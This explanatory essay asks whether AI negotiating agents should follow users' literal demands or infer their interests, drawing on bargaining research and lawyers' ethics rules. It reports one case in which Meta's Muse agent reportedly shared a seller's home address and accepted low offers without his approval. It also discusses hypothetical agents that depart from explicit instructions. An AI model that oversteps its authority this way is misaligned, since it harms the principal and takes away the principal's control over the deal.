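# Should AI negotiating agents pursue a user's stated demands or the interests behind them?

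## What is the difference between a demand and an interest, and why does it matter for an AI agent?

An AI negotiating agent is software, usually built around a large language model, that bargains or settles disputes for a person or a firm. It exchanges messages or phone calls with the other side, makes and answers offers and, where its user allows it, closes the deal. The agent's principal is the person it acts for. Economists and lawyers have long used the word for people who hire human agents, and *The Coasean Singularity?*, a survey by Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues of what AI agents may do to markets, extends it to anyone who deploys an AI agent. The counterparty is the person, firm or agent on the other side.

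A demand, which negotiation teachers also call a position, is what a party says it wants from the other side, such as a price or a refund. An interest is the need, aim or worry that led the party to make the demand. *Interests Versus Positions* (2021), a law-school handout from the Environmental Dispute Resolution Program, describes interests as the "why" and positions as the "what" or "how". The difference matters because a principal usually starts by giving the agent a demand, and two people can make the same demand for quite different reasons. An agent that has heard only the demand must follow it literally, act on its own interpretation of the interest, or ask the principal.

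Agents already face this choice in ordinary commerce. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) reports that Walmart began using Pactum's platform to renegotiate supplier contracts in 2022 because its human negotiators could not have handled them one at a time. Pactum's agents now handle matters including payment terms and price discounts for Walmart, according to Procurement Magazine (2026). Consumers now use agents too. In September 2026 Meta launched Muse, which Constantin (2026), in *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent*, describes as an agent that books, buys and negotiates for its user. Meta told NPR for *AI agents can save you money* (2026) that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had created one within a month and a half. One user, a retired technology worker in Houston, had Muse cancel a subscription by phone and negotiate a lower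 price on another, which saves him about $500 a year. CarEdge offers car buyers automated negotiation with dealers, as Kern (2026) explains in *Anthropic's AI Debate Exposes Consumer Rights Blind Spot*, and a business owner in CBS News' *How people are using AI agents to handle annoying tasks* got $250 back by having an agent handle her online returns. Most shoppers would still rather handle the final purchase themselves, according to surveys cited by NPR.

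### The window and the orange

Mary Parker Follett, an American writer on management, set out the modern form of the distinction in a January 1925 lecture, *Constructive Conflict* (Follett, 1925). She recalls sitting in a small room of the Harvard library with another reader, who wanted the window open while she wanted it shut. Their demands were incompatible, but he only wanted more air and she only wanted to keep the north wind off herself. They satisfied both interests by opening a window in the next room, where nobody was sitting.

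Follett called this outcome integration and contrasted it with domination, in which one side wins, and compromise, in which each side gives something up. She disliked compromise partly because people who expect to meet in the middle ask for more than they want. In a Massachusetts wage dispute of her day, the lowest-paid women earned $8 or $9 a week, and two of their representatives demanded a minimum of $22.40. The employers learned nothing from that figure about what the women thought they ought to have. A demand can therefore conceal both the reason for wanting something and the amount that would be enough. Follett advised employers to look for "the real demand as against the demand put forward", and warned that people sometimes hide their motives on purpose and sometimes do not know them.

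Roger Fisher and William Ury retold the library story in their widely read handbook, *Getting to Yes* (1981). Wolters Kluwer's *To Mary Parker Follett* says they gave too little credit to Follett, its source. A second story, in which two people want the same orange, has become just as common in classrooms. In one version, which O'Reilly's *Truth 4. Win–win, win–lose, and lose–lose negotiations* also credits to Follett, two sisters cut the orange in half. One squeezes her half and throws away the peel, while the other grates her peel and throws away the juice. In another version, somebody asks each of them why she wants the orange, and one gets all the peel and the other all the juice.

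In *Notes on Negotiations 101*, Rowe (2004) describes asking her students at MIT how often life offers a perfect fit like the orange, where both sides get everything they want. They answered that such fits are uncommon because time, space and money are scarce. Her more typical example is a couple who share the housework. If one loves to cook and the other loves to clean, both are better off when each does the chore they love than when they split every chore evenly. Neither gets everything, but each gives way on what matters less to them in return for what matters more, a trade that negotiation scholars call logrolling.

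Logrolling needs at least two issues, and in practice this is what separates integrative from distributive bargaining. Distributive bargaining divides a fixed amount, so each dollar one side gains is a dollar the other loses. Integrative bargaining increases the total value of the deal. Vaccaro and colleagues ran a competition between AI negotiators with about 120,000 negotiations. The distributive case was the sale of a chair, and one of the integrative cases was a landlord and tenant with several terms to settle. Moving from the halved orange to the peel and the juice is a Pareto improvement, a change that leaves at least one party better off and nobody worse off.

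### The deposit dispute

Suppose a tenant has moved out of her flat and tells her agent, "Get my full $2,000 deposit back." The landlord is willing to pay the full amount, but only after three months. He would also agree to pay $1,500 within three days and give her a written reference.

Whether the second deal is better for her depends on facts that are not in her instruction. Suppose she is short of cash and the owner of her next flat wants a reference. If having the money now is worth $300 to her and the reference is worth $400, the second deal is worth $1,500 + $300 + $400 = $2,200 to her, compared with $2,000 for the deal she asked for. It costs the landlord about $1,520, including a little of his time for the letter, instead of $2,000. Compared with late full payment, she gains $200 and he saves about $480, so the second deal is a Pareto improvement even though it pays her $500 less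 than she demanded.

If instead she has savings and has already signed for a flat, the same $1,500 is worth $1,500 to her, and she loses the landlord's $480. If she needs only the cash, the second deal is worth $1,800, and if she needs only the reference, $1,900. It beats the demand only if she has both needs, so an agent that correctly identified one of them could still wrongly choose the second deal.

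These figures also leave out respect. Rowe, who worked for years as an ombudsman, holds that respect is a real part of what people bargain for, and that a sense of humiliation lies behind much of the destructive behaviour she has seen in disputes. A tenant who believes her landlord is cheating her may want all $2,000 because full payment would also be an admission that she left the flat in good order. For her, payment in full is very close to the interest behind the demand, and a reference letter would not make up for the missing $500.

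A negotiator also needs to know two other things to decide when to stop. The first is the best alternative to a negotiated agreement (BATNA), which is what a party would do if the talks failed. For the tenant, it might be a claim in small-claims court. *Cooperative or Interest-Based Negotiation*, a textbook chapter, describes the BATNA as the basis of comparison that protects a negotiator from bad decisions. The BATNA determines the second, the reservation value, which is the worst terms a party would accept rather than walk away. If the tenant expects little from a court after fees and months of waiting, her reservation value may be far below $2,000, but an agent can't learn it from her demand. An agent that treats $2,000 as her reservation value will turn down offers she would have been glad to accept. One that treats it as an opening bid, like the $22.40 in Massachusetts, may concede money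 she meant to keep.

Her mandate is what she has authorised the agent to accept, offer or disclose, and it is separate from both her demand and her interests. Here it is one sentence long and sets no date for payment. It also doesn't say whether the agent may tell the landlord that she is short of cash, which might move him to pay quickly or might encourage him to offer less. Companies that buy through agents are also still working out how much authority to give the software, according to PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026). Colliander's *AI ska förhandla din lön* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has looked at one remedy, a document that the user signs to confirm the agent's task and the rules it must follow.

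### Three agents with the same instruction

A literal agent pursues the tenant's stated demand. It presses for $2,000, turns down $1,500 and comes back with a promise of full payment in three months. Even this agent has interpreted her demand, because she never mentioned a date and it assumed that a late payment would count as success. It has done its job well if she needed neither cash nor a reference. But if she needed both, the agent has cost her $200 and may have lost her the next flat, even though it got what she asked for.

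An inferring agent acts on its own estimate of the interest. It might see in her email that she is applying for flats and that her bank has warned her about an overdraft, conclude that she needs money and a reference, and accept the $1,500. If the estimate is correct, she is $200 better off without any effort. But if the emails are old, or her new landlord never asked for a reference, the agent has given away $500 against her explicit instructions.

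An asking agent consults her before it departs from the demand. It lets her choose between $2,000 in three months and $1,500 this week with a reference. If the agent just asks what she wants, she will probably repeat that she wants her deposit back. Two concrete offers make her consider, perhaps for the first time, how much the earlier date and the reference matter to her. The agent must first find the second offer by exploring terms with the landlord that nobody told it to explore.

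| Agent | Worth to her if she needs cash and a reference | Worth to her if she needs neither |
|---|---|---|
| Literal | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| Inferring, correct estimate | $2,200 | $2,000 |
| Inferring, wrong estimate | $2,000 | $1,500 |
| Asking | $2,200, less the cost of the question | $2,000, less the cost of the question |

On these numbers, the asking agent looks best as long as its question causes her little trouble. But asking could be a problem if the landlord's offer lapses while she is at work, or if she hired the agent so that she wouldn't have to think about the deposit again. Wrongly giving up the demand costs her $500 and wrongly holding to it costs $200, so the inferring agent should be well over half sure that giving it up is right before doing so without asking her. One can calculate how sure it should be and when a question is worth asking.

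### Is the gap wider with an AI agent?

Human agents also misread their clients, but several features of AI agents probably make the problem worse, starting with how little the user tells them. Shahidi and colleagues describe two reasons an agent may not know its principal's full preferences. The principal may be unable to state them completely or consistently, and the agent may misinterpret what she does state. Both problems get worse as she cares about more things. They point out that a person selling a house mostly cares about price and speed, whereas a buyer may care about dozens of features, from the commute to the age of the building. The deposit negotiation seems as simple as the seller's, with only an amount to settle, until the landlord also brings up a date and a letter.

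A human representative would often have learned these in passing. A friend who helped the tenant pack knows that she is moving and short of money, and a lawyer would have heard it in the first meeting. An AI agent starts without that shared history unless the user opens her records to it. When she does, the agent can sometimes serve an interest she has made no demand about. The Houston man in NPR's report had asked Muse only to clear out old emails. Muse noticed that some shirts he had bought for about $70 were now on sale at the same store. It suggested that he ask for the difference and supplied the wording after the store first refused. He got $54.11 back and said he would never have thought of asking.

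Having this kind of access does not settle what the agent may do with the information it finds. Matt Robb, a technology reviewer in Toronto, used Meta's AI agent, Muse, to sell a keyboard on Facebook Marketplace and entered his address as the pickup location. Muse gave the address to a buyer. Bot Mutiny's *Meta's Muse AI Agent Shared a Seller's Home Address* (2026) summarises an interview in which Robb told the Guardian that he had never permitted this and that Muse had also accepted low offers without his approval. When Sood (2026) wrote about the case in *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents*, Meta was still investigating, and it was unclear whether Muse had overstepped its permissions or acted on an authorisation Robb had already given. This is one seller's account of one sale, but it illustrates the problem with giving an agent sparse instructions. A seller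 who enters a pickup address plainly intends buyers to collect the goods there, but he may still expect to decide which buyer gets the address, and when.

Speed made the problem worse. The buyer and his family were outside the building a few hours after his first message, and Robb's own first message to him came a day later. A human agent who needs a week to reach terms gives the principal a week to say that she meant something else. The user may not catch the error afterwards either. Colliander reports that in Project Deal, an Anthropic experiment with agents that traded real goods, stronger models got better deals and the participants did not notice the difference.

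An AI agent can also repeat a mistake about interests across far more negotiations than a person can. Human Progress' *Contract negotiation bots could soon be on both sides of the table* quotes work by the procurement researchers Remko Van Hoek and Mary Lacity, who say that one bot can run 2,000 negotiations at the same time. A lawyer who wrongly assumes that tenants always prefer fast money harms a few clients a year, but an agent that made the same assumption in 2,000 deposit disputes, each like that of the tenant who needs neither cash nor a reference, would cost its users a total of $1 million. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of bargaining in supply chains, makes the broader point that automation can scale both gains and systematic errors across transactions.

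On the other hand, an AI agent can ask the user a question at any hour for almost nothing, whereas a lawyer's question costs the client money and a busy lawyer may not ask it. The agent can also ask at the moment an offer arrives, when the answer is most useful. But the user's attention is limited, and a user who gets twenty questions about a $2,000 deposit may reasonably wonder why she delegated the negotiation. According to Colliander, Anthropic is weighing how often an agent should check in with its principal during a negotiation.

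Patience also helps. Shahidi and colleagues expect agents to persist through repeated failures, and to collect and compare many quotes in parallel, at far lower cost than a person could. The tenant's agent can keep asking the landlord about earlier payment, part payment and references, and so bring her real alternatives instead of a single yes or no. But an agent that keeps talking won't necessarily hold firm. According to *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026), frontier models routinely abandon contested positions after limited resistance, and an agent that does so can end up at $1,500 without any understanding of her interests.

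Comparing the AI with a human agent also makes the human option look better than it is, because in a dispute this small there is usually nobody to hire. The business owner who told CBS News about her returns used to let them go because they were too annoying to pursue. The tenant's realistic alternative is to write to the landlord herself. She would know how badly she needs the money, but she might well insist on $2,000 throughout and never learn that he would have written the reference.

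## What does bargaining research say is lost when people argue over demands?

Bargaining researchers measure a loss like the tenant's missed reference by comparing the deal two people reached with the best deal they could have reached. They can do this exactly in a laboratory, where they set in advance what each possible agreement is worth to each side. They usually compare deals by joint gain, the total value of a deal to both parties.

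### From labour relations to *Getting to Yes*

Richard Walton and Robert McKersie supplied much of the vocabulary in *A Behavioral Theory of Labor Negotiations* (1965), a study of bargaining between unions and employers. They described four processes within a single negotiation: distributive bargaining, integrative bargaining, attitudinal structuring and intraorganizational bargaining. Attitudinal structuring is what each side does to shape its relationship with the other. Intraorganizational bargaining takes place within each side, for example when a union's negotiator has to persuade the members to accept less than they asked for. When someone sends an AI agent to negotiate, the intraorganizational bargaining is between that person and the agent, over what to ask for and what to accept.

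According to *Multi-issue offers strategy and joint gains in negotiations* (Yao, Brett and colleagues, 2021), Walton and McKersie saw two routes to joint gains. The parties can tell each other accurately how much each issue matters to them, or they can consider several issues at once, so that they can concede on one in exchange for a gain on another. An instruction like "Get my full $2,000 deposit back" helps with neither, since it names a single issue and gives no reason.

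In *Getting to Yes*, Fisher and Ury turned the distinction into advice for negotiators. They argue in the first chapter against bargaining over positions, because people who defend a position come to identify with it and then find it hard to back down without losing face. They advise negotiators instead to separate the people from the problem, so that the tenant's anger at her landlord doesn't decide the argument about money, and to focus on interests rather than positions. They also recommend inventing options that would benefit both sides before choosing one, and insisting on objective criteria, such as a market price, to settle remaining disagreements.

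A negotiator looks for the other side's interests by asking why they want what they demand and why they have not already agreed to her proposal. Fisher and Ury still want people to hold firmly to their own interests while staying flexible about which position would serve them, so the tenant could insist on having money this week but be flexible about the amount.

They also claimed that the method would work with one issue or several, with hard bargainers or friendly ones, and even in talks with hijackers. *In Whose Interest?* (Cutcher-Gershenfeld, Kochan and Wells, 2001) quotes their statement that "Principled negotiation is an all purpose strategy" and then examines how the idea had fared in American labour relations.

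### A trade across two issues

Suppose the tenant and her landlord had two other things to settle in the month before she moved out. She wanted to stay 20 days past the end of her lease, and he wanted her out on the last day. He also wanted her to repaint the flat, and she didn't want to. Each extra day would save her $40 on a temporary room and cost him $15 in rent from the next tenant, so the 20 days were worth $800 to her and $300 to him. Painting would take up a weekend she valued at $200, but if she didn't do it, he would have to pay a decorator $700.

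The table values each agreement by how much better it is for each of them than losing on both issues.

| Agreement | Worth to her | Worth to him | Joint gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| She wins both demands: 20 days, no painting | $800 + $200 = $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
| He wins both demands: no extra days, she paints | $0 | $300 + $700 = $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Even split on each issue: 10 days, she paints half | $400 + $100 = $500 | $150 + $350 = $500 | $1,000 |
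| Trade: 20 days, she paints all of it | $800 | $700 | $1,500 |
| Reverse trade: no extra days, no painting | $200 | $300 | $500 |

The first three agreements are each worth $1,000 in total. If the two argue over their demands, the better arguer gets more of that $1,000, and if both are reasonable, they will probably meet in the middle. The even split feels fair, but it wastes $500. The trade leaves her $300 better off than the even split and him $200 better off, although each gives up one of two demands completely.

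The direction of the trade also matters. If she gives up the extra days and he gives up the painting, each still wins one demand and loses one, but both end up worse off than if they had split everything evenly.

Logrolling is one way to reconcile interests. Pruitt (1983), in *Achieving Integrative Agreements*, also lists expanding the pie, which means finding more of whatever the parties are short of, and nonspecific compensation, in which one party gets what it wants and compensates the other with something unrelated. In the deposit dispute, the landlord's reference letter was nonspecific compensation for the $500 he would keep. Each method depends on somebody finding out what the other side values.

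### Why bargainers miss the trade

Pruitt and Lewis studied both of Walton and McKersie's routes in a 1975 experiment. Their bargainers had to reach a deal without having seen how much the other person would earn from each possible term. As Yao and colleagues report, Pruitt and Lewis concluded that a typical bargainer needs some minimum of information about the other's profits before he can devise an integrative option, and that the two probably need some trust before they will exchange it. This became the standard account of how joint gains come about, in which people who trust each other share information, learn about each other's priorities, and can then propose the right trade.

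Pruitt and Lewis also saw people reach such agreements with much less talk about priorities. These bargainers offered the other person various packages that would earn themselves the same profit, and lowered their target only when none appealed. Pruitt and Lewis called this "heuristic trial and error." For example, the tenant could aim for $800 of value and offer the landlord two packages that are each worth that much to her. She could stay 20 days and do all the painting, or stay 15 days and do none. The first package is worth $700 to the landlord and the second only $75, so he picks the first without either of them having to explain anything.

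Later studies of package offers had mixed results. Among those that counted how often people made such offers spontaneously, one linked them to higher joint gains, one to lower, and a third found no significant relationship. Yao and colleagues then pooled the results of earlier studies in a meta-analysis and found that frequent package offers predicted higher joint gains, even after controlling for how much information the parties had shared. In their own study of senior managers, negotiators with little trust in the other side made more package offers than trusting ones did, and an experiment designed to test the causal link gave the same result. Parties with little trust in each other can therefore still avoid a poor deal if they bargain over the issues as a package instead of settling them one at a time.

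Many people never look for a trade because they don't expect to find one. *Social perception in negotiation* (Thompson and Hastie, 1990) reports two studies of how accurately negotiators judge the other side's interests and how this affects the deal. Most negotiators began by expecting the other party's interests to be completely opposed to their own, an error researchers call the fixed-pie assumption. A tenant who makes this error assumes that because the 20 days matter a great deal to her, they matter just as much to the other party. She then sees only the first three rows of the table and has no reason to ask about decorators.

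*Information exchange in negotiation* (Thompson, 1991) reports experiments in which joint outcomes improved significantly even when only one of the two bargainers gave or sought information. Those who gave information did not earn less than their opponents as a result, though they might against a counterparty that sets out to exploit what it learns. The accuracy of negotiators' judgments was strongly related to how well they did.

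The fixed-pie assumption can hurt both sides even when they want the same thing. Suppose the tenant and the landlord would both prefer to inspect the flat on a Saturday. She assumes he will insist on a weekday, so she offers Wednesday, and he accepts because he thinks Wednesday suits her. Thompson and Hrebec (1996), in *Lose-lose agreements in interdependent decision making*, call this a lose-lose agreement, meaning one that leaves both sides worse off than another agreement they could have made. They pooled 32 experiments and found that about one agreement in five was of this kind. To avoid it, the tenant and landlord only needed to learn that they agreed, whereas improving on the even split in the table requires finding a trade.

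Opening demands seem to matter most on issues where both sides want the same outcome. O'Connor (1997), in *Motives and Cognitions in Negotiation*, found that first offers largely determined what happened on these issues, while negotiators tended to settle issues suited to a trade by exchanging information. An opening demand for Wednesday may therefore end up in the agreement.

De Dreu, Weingart and Kwon (2000), in *Influence of social motives on integrative negotiation*, pooled 28 studies to test dual concern theory, which explains a negotiator's behaviour by how much she cares about her own outcome and how much about the other side's. As Schei and colleagues (2008) summarise the theory in *Are individualistic orientations collectively valuable*, someone who cares a lot about both tends to exchange information and solve problems, while someone who cares only about herself tends to use pressure.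 In the pooled studies, negotiators who wanted both sides to do well argued less, solved more problems and reached higher joint outcomes than selfish ones, but only when their resistance to yielding was high or unknown, not when it was low.

The table shows fairly clearly why this might happen. Two considerate people who yield easily will agree on ten days and half the painting within a minute, and each will feel that the other has been generous. If each cares about the other but refuses to accept less than $600, they can't settle for the even split and have to keep looking until they find the trade. Firmness helps here because each person holds out for a total value rather than a particular number of days. An agent that concedes as soon as the other side pushes back would miss the trade, as would one that never concedes anything.

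### Interest-based bargaining between unions and employers

American unions and employers have tried Fisher and Ury's advice on real contracts, under the name "interest-based bargaining." Negotiators who train in it learn to set up joint committees that gather data before the talks and develop options during them. Cutcher-Gershenfeld, Kochan and Wells (1998), in *How do labor and management view collective bargaining?*, give several examples. In 1998, all the major health care facilities in Minneapolis used a problem-solving approach to agree with their nurses on staffing and professional development. The commuter airline American Eagle and its pilots used one to reach a 15-year agreement.

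A telephone survey of 1,557 union and management negotiators examined how common such cases were. Most of them were lead negotiators on contracts that came up between 1993 and 1996. It was the first national random-sample survey of its kind, and almost three-quarters of eligible people took part.

| | Union negotiators | Management negotiators |
|---|---|---|
| Had heard of interest-based bargaining | 76.1% | 61.9% |
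| Had used it | 47.3% | 35.2% |
| Preferred it, among those who had used it | 55.8% | 80.1% |
| Rated it excellent or very good, among those aware of it | 31.1% | 40.3% |
| Rated traditional bargaining excellent or very good, same group | 37.8% | 22.4% |

Managers who had tried the method liked it far more than union negotiators did. If it reliably produced gains for both sides, the two groups would probably like it about equally.

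In a 2001 article, Cutcher-Gershenfeld and colleagues compared the contracts of 586 pairs of opposing union and management negotiators. Negotiators who had used the method reached more agreements on complicated workplace questions. Among union negotiators, 28.8% of those who had used it reported a new or restructured joint committee and 13.2% reported team-based work or job rotation, compared with 18.0% and 5.0% of those who had not. Wage increases were equally common in both groups, at about 96%.

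The results were less favorable when Cutcher-Gershenfeld and colleagues divided the experienced negotiators by whether they preferred the method. Only 50.9% of union negotiators who preferred it reported a benefit increase, compared with 86.1% of those who preferred traditional bargaining, and they reported improvements in job security less often (26.1% against 41.0%). Managers who preferred it also reported fewer benefit increases, but far fewer benefit cuts. The researchers thought much of this looked more like power bargaining than mutual gain. They expected it to reinforce a fear they had often heard from union negotiators, that a problem-solving approach leaves unions exposed to management's usual tactics.

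The figures can't establish that the method caused these results. Negotiators reported whether they had ever used it, but they may not have used it for the contract they were describing. A union in a weak position might also be more willing to try something new, and would win less whatever it tried. The two sides also gave different accounts of the same contract, each tending to report the terms that favoured it. Still, a negotiator's enthusiasm for serving interests appears to be poor evidence that the people he represents are getting more.

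In *Taking Stock*, Cutcher-Gershenfeld and Kochan (2004) drew on two national surveys and found that nearly half of the parties had some experience with interest-based bargaining, but relatively few said that their relationship with the other side was improving. In *Collective bargaining in the twenty-first century*, they and colleagues later found that the method was widely used but that underlying tensions between labour and management complicated its use.

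### Somebody still has to divide the gain

James White, a law professor, reviewed *Getting to Yes* for the Journal of Legal Education in 1984. He complained that the book passes over the main business of negotiating, which is deciding who gets how much. A rough version of Fisher's reply has become famous. The blog post *The Over-Emphasis on Integrative Negotiation Pedagogy* gives it from memory, saying that he wrote about the world as he wished it to be and not as it was. Fisher also had a more substantial answer. He accepted that people must divide things but denied that they can only do so by hard bargaining over positions. He and Ury had proposed objective criteria as another way to do it.

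Both parties gain something in the painting example. The trade creates $500 more than the even split, but the table doesn't determine who should get it. The tenant could pay the landlord up to $300 on top of the trade, or the landlord could pay the tenant up to $200, and both would still do at least as well as with the even split. Within that range, the bargaining is purely distributive.

Objective criteria narrow the range only if the landlord and tenant can agree on the criteria. He might propose that a tenant who stays on should make up the rent he loses. That sounds fair, but it would cost her $300 and give him the whole extra $500. She might propose that a landlord should pay for work done on his flat, at $200 for her weekend, which would give her the whole $500. Each can choose a respectable principle that suits them, much as White would have expected. If they accept both principles,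 she pays him a net $100 and they finish with $700 and $800. Fisher could fairly say that arguing about principles is better than arguing about who is more stubborn.

White's argument is strongest when there is nothing to trade, as when the tenant needs neither quick cash nor a reference. It is hard to say how many negotiations are like this. The laboratory studies can't show how common they are, because experimenters design the tasks so that joint gain is possible. The rate of one lose-lose agreement in five therefore applies only to negotiations where both sides could have gained. Law teachers still disagree, in that blog post and elsewhere, about whether their courses spend too much time on such cases.

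### Where a demand ends and an interest begins

Provis (1996) doubts the distinction between interests and positions. He argues in *Interests vs positions* that both words are ambiguous, and that attending to interests while ignoring positions can be counterproductive.

The deposit dispute shows this ambiguity. The tenant demands $2,000, and her interest is in having cash this week. But she could also demand cash this week, and if asked why, she'll say she wants to avoid an overdraft. Asked why again, she might say she wants a clean record for her next landlord. Each answer is the interest behind the previous one, but it can also be treated as a position with a further interest behind it. An agent that stops after one "why" will press for a fast payment. If it goes on to the third, it may decide that she doesn't need the landlord's money at all and should talk to her bank.

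A defender of Fisher and Ury can concede this and keep the method. A negotiator needs to go only far enough along the chain to reach something the other side can grant without giving up too much, even if it isn't the true interest at the bottom. In this case, one step reaches the early payment. This reply works well for a person thinking about her own affairs, since she will notice when the questions have moved away from what she cares about. It gives less guidance to an agent, which has to decide how many steps it may take on a user's behalf.

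Provis also holds that positions are useful in negotiation, especially for communication and in bargaining between groups. The research on package offers supports him on communication. Yao and colleagues cite Pruitt's remark that a proposal reveals something about motives, because the other side can compare what it asks for with what it might have asked for. If the tenant's agent asks for 20 days and doesn't mention the painting, the landlord has learned something he can use. In group bargaining, positions help members hold their negotiator to account. Cutcher-Gershenfeld and colleagues observe that union members and other constituents tend to raise issues as positions first and to look for tangible results when they vote on a deal. A member can check whether she got the raise she asked for much more easily than whether somebody served her underlying interests, and a user who reads her agent's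 report afterwards faces much the same problem.

His last objection is that trading may not be possible when a dispute is about values or perceptions, as it is for the tenant who wants full payment as an admission from her landlord.

### Whose interests the experiments tested

In nearly all of this research, people bargain for themselves. The laboratory negotiators misjudged what the other side wanted, but they knew their own payoffs because the experimenter had supplied them. The labour surveys do concern representatives, but the interviewers spoke only to the negotiators and not to the workers they represented, so the answers can't show whether the negotiators had understood those workers correctly.

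Outside the laboratory, people are often unsure of their own priorities, and Yao and colleagues suggest that bargaining helps them work these out. When a negotiator concedes from an offer that favours her on every issue, she has to decide which issue she minds losing least. The tenant who has to give up either ten days or her weekend may realise only then how much she dreads moving into a temporary room. If an agent makes that choice for her, she never has to think about it, and the agent must learn her priorities some other way.

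The agent's mistakes about the user are also harder to catch than its mistakes about the landlord. If it wrongly assumes that he cares more about the extra days than about the painting, he will turn down its offers until it reconsiders. But if it wrongly assumes that she would hate to lose her weekend and wouldn't much mind leaving on time, it will reject the trade even if the landlord proposes it, because she isn't in the conversation to correct it.

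## When may a lawyer or other representative depart from what the client said?

Lawyers often negotiate without the client present, so the legal profession has had to decide which choices they may make alone. In the United States, most of the answers come from the Model Rules of Professional Conduct, which the American Bar Association (ABA) drafts and the states adopt with their own changes. A lawyer who breaks a state's version can be disciplined and, at worst, disbarred. Reed Smith's *Ethical Quandaries in Legal Practice* (2024), a law firm's training material, reprints the rules on authority and communication with the official comments.

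The American Bar Association's *Excerpts from the ABA Model Rules of Professional Conduct for Lawyers* opens with a preamble that describes several roles for a lawyer. An advocate "zealously asserts the client's position", while a negotiator "seeks a result advantageous to the client". The rules themselves allow much less discretion than the second description, which on its own might let a lawyer swap a client's demand for something better.

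### Objectives, means and offers

Under Rule 1.2(a), the client decides the objectives and also whether to settle. The lawyer must consult her about the means of reaching those objectives, but may take steps she has impliedly authorised. A lawyer can therefore choose the arguments in a letter to a landlord, but can't settle with the landlord on terms the client has not approved.

According to the comments, when lawyers and clients discuss means, clients usually defer to lawyers on technical, legal and tactical questions, and lawyers usually defer to clients on expense and on harm to other people. If the tenant in the deposit dispute doesn't want to threaten a landlord who is also her neighbour, her lawyer would normally drop the threat. When the two still disagree, they should look for a solution both can accept, but the rule doesn't give either of them the final decision.

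A comment to the District of Columbia's version, on the D.C. Bar's website, acknowledges that the boundary between objectives and means isn't always clear. The tenant's $2,000 could be her objective, or a means of paying the deposit on her next flat. If it is only a means, her lawyer might think he could accept $1,500 and a reference instead. But under the settlement rule the decision is hers however he classifies the money, because accepting less than she claimed is a settlement.

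Under Rule 1.4 and its comments, a lawyer who receives a settlement offer must promptly tell the client its terms, unless she has already said that such an offer would be acceptable or unacceptable, or has authorised him to accept or reject it. She can give that authority at the start, for instance by telling him to accept anything above $1,700. He may rely on it until circumstances change materially, and she may withdraw it at any time.

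The duty to pass on offers varies by jurisdiction. The District of Columbia includes it in the text of its rule, according to the D.C. Bar. California requires lawyers to pass on written offers but only those oral offers they consider significant, as *New Rules of Professional Conduct for California Lawyers* explains. ABA guidelines go beyond the minimum and recommend, as best practice, that lawyers report offers even when the client has given broad authority to settle, according to New York Legal Ethics Reporter's *Examining ABA Guidelines on Settlement Negotiations*.

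If there is time, a lawyer should go through the important terms of a proposed deal with the client before agreeing to it, though he usually needn't describe his negotiating strategy in detail. During a trial, he may have to act first and tell the client afterwards. An organisation with many routine legal matters can arrange for its lawyer to report only occasionally. A lawyer may also delay news that would probably make a client act rashly, but he can't withhold information for his own convenience.

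### When the lawyer thinks the client is wrong

A lawyer who believes the tenant is asking for the wrong thing can tell her so. Rule 2.1 requires independent judgment and candid advice, and it allows a lawyer to raise moral, economic, social and political considerations as well as legal ones. He can point out that $1,500 this week might do more for her than $2,000 in three months, even though her overdraft is not a legal question. Ordinarily he can wait until she asks for advice, but if her plan is likely to have serious legal consequences for her, his duty to communicate may require him to advise her unasked. She still makes the decision after hearing his advice.

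Rule 1.14 makes a limited exception for clients whose ability to make considered decisions is diminished by youth, mental impairment or another cause. The lawyer must still maintain a normal relationship with such a client as far as he reasonably can. He may take protective action only if she can't adequately act in her own interest and is at risk of substantial physical, financial or other harm. He might consult her family or, in a serious case, ask a court to appoint a guardian. In judging her capacity, he should consider whether she can explain her reasoning and whether the decision fits her long-standing values. Turning down a good offer doesn't by itself show diminished capacity, so the tenant's lawyer couldn't use this rule to accept $1,500 because he thinks she is being stubborn.

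If the lawyer's advice fails and the client insists on a course that he finds repugnant or fundamentally disagrees with, Rule 1.16 allows him to withdraw. He may need a court's permission, and he must protect her interests as he withdraws, for example by giving her notice and returning her papers. The client can also dismiss him. But a lawyer who stays on can't quietly ignore an instruction he disagrees with. If he intends to act against her instructions, perhaps because following them would involve him in fraud, he has to consult her about the limits on what he will do.

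### Two Supreme Court cases

The US Supreme Court considered the line between objectives and means in criminal cases in *Jones v. Barnes* (1983). A man appealing against a robbery conviction wanted his court-appointed lawyer to raise several arguments, but the lawyer thought most of them would not help and concentrated on three. The Court held that the constitutional right to counsel did not require the lawyer to raise every plausible argument his client asked for, because good advocates choose the strongest points and weak ones can obscure them. The defendant keeps a few fundamental decisions, including whether to plead guilty, give up a jury trial, testify or appeal.

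The justices disagreed about how much the client should decide. William Brennan, dissenting, thought lawyers should help clients present the case they want. Even Harry Blackmun, who agreed with the result, believed lawyers had an ethical duty to raise any plausible argument their clients insisted on.

The Supreme Court reached the opposite result in *McCoy v. Louisiana* (2018). Prosecutors charged Robert McCoy with killing three members of his estranged wife's family and sought the death penalty. Because the evidence was strong, his lawyer, Larry English, decided that McCoy's best chance of staying alive was to admit the killings and ask the jury for mercy. McCoy objected and insisted that he was innocent, but English told the jury that McCoy was the killer. The jury sentenced McCoy to death.

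The Supreme Court ordered a new trial by six votes to three. Ruth Bader Ginsburg wrote for the majority that the choice to maintain innocence concerns the objective of the defence and so belongs to the client. A defendant might care more about avoiding the shame of admitting he killed his family than about avoiding execution. English had acted on his own view that McCoy's interest was survival. The Court didn't need to decide whether this was the better strategy, and McCoy didn't have to show that another defence would have saved him. Samuel Alito, dissenting, pointed out that English had admitted the killings but not the intent that first-degree murder requires, which made the dispute look more like one about tactics.

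The result depended on McCoy's objection. In *Florida v. Nixon* (2004), a lawyer had explained a similar plan to a client who neither agreed nor objected, and the Court held that the lawyer could proceed without express consent. So a lawyer who has consulted his client can act on his own view of her interests if she stays silent, but not if she objects. These rulings concern criminal trials, but they fit the settlement rule in civil disputes, where the client can also refuse a deal her lawyer thinks is good for her.

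### A settlement without authority

The American Law Institute (ALI), an organisation of judges, lawyers and scholars, publishes Restatements, which summarise the law that American judges have developed case by case. Under section 22 of its *Restatement of the Law Governing Lawyers* (2000), the client decides whether to settle, on what terms, and whether to appeal, and makes the main decisions in a criminal case. The client may hand the settlement decision to her lawyer, but she can take it back even if she signed a contract promising not to.

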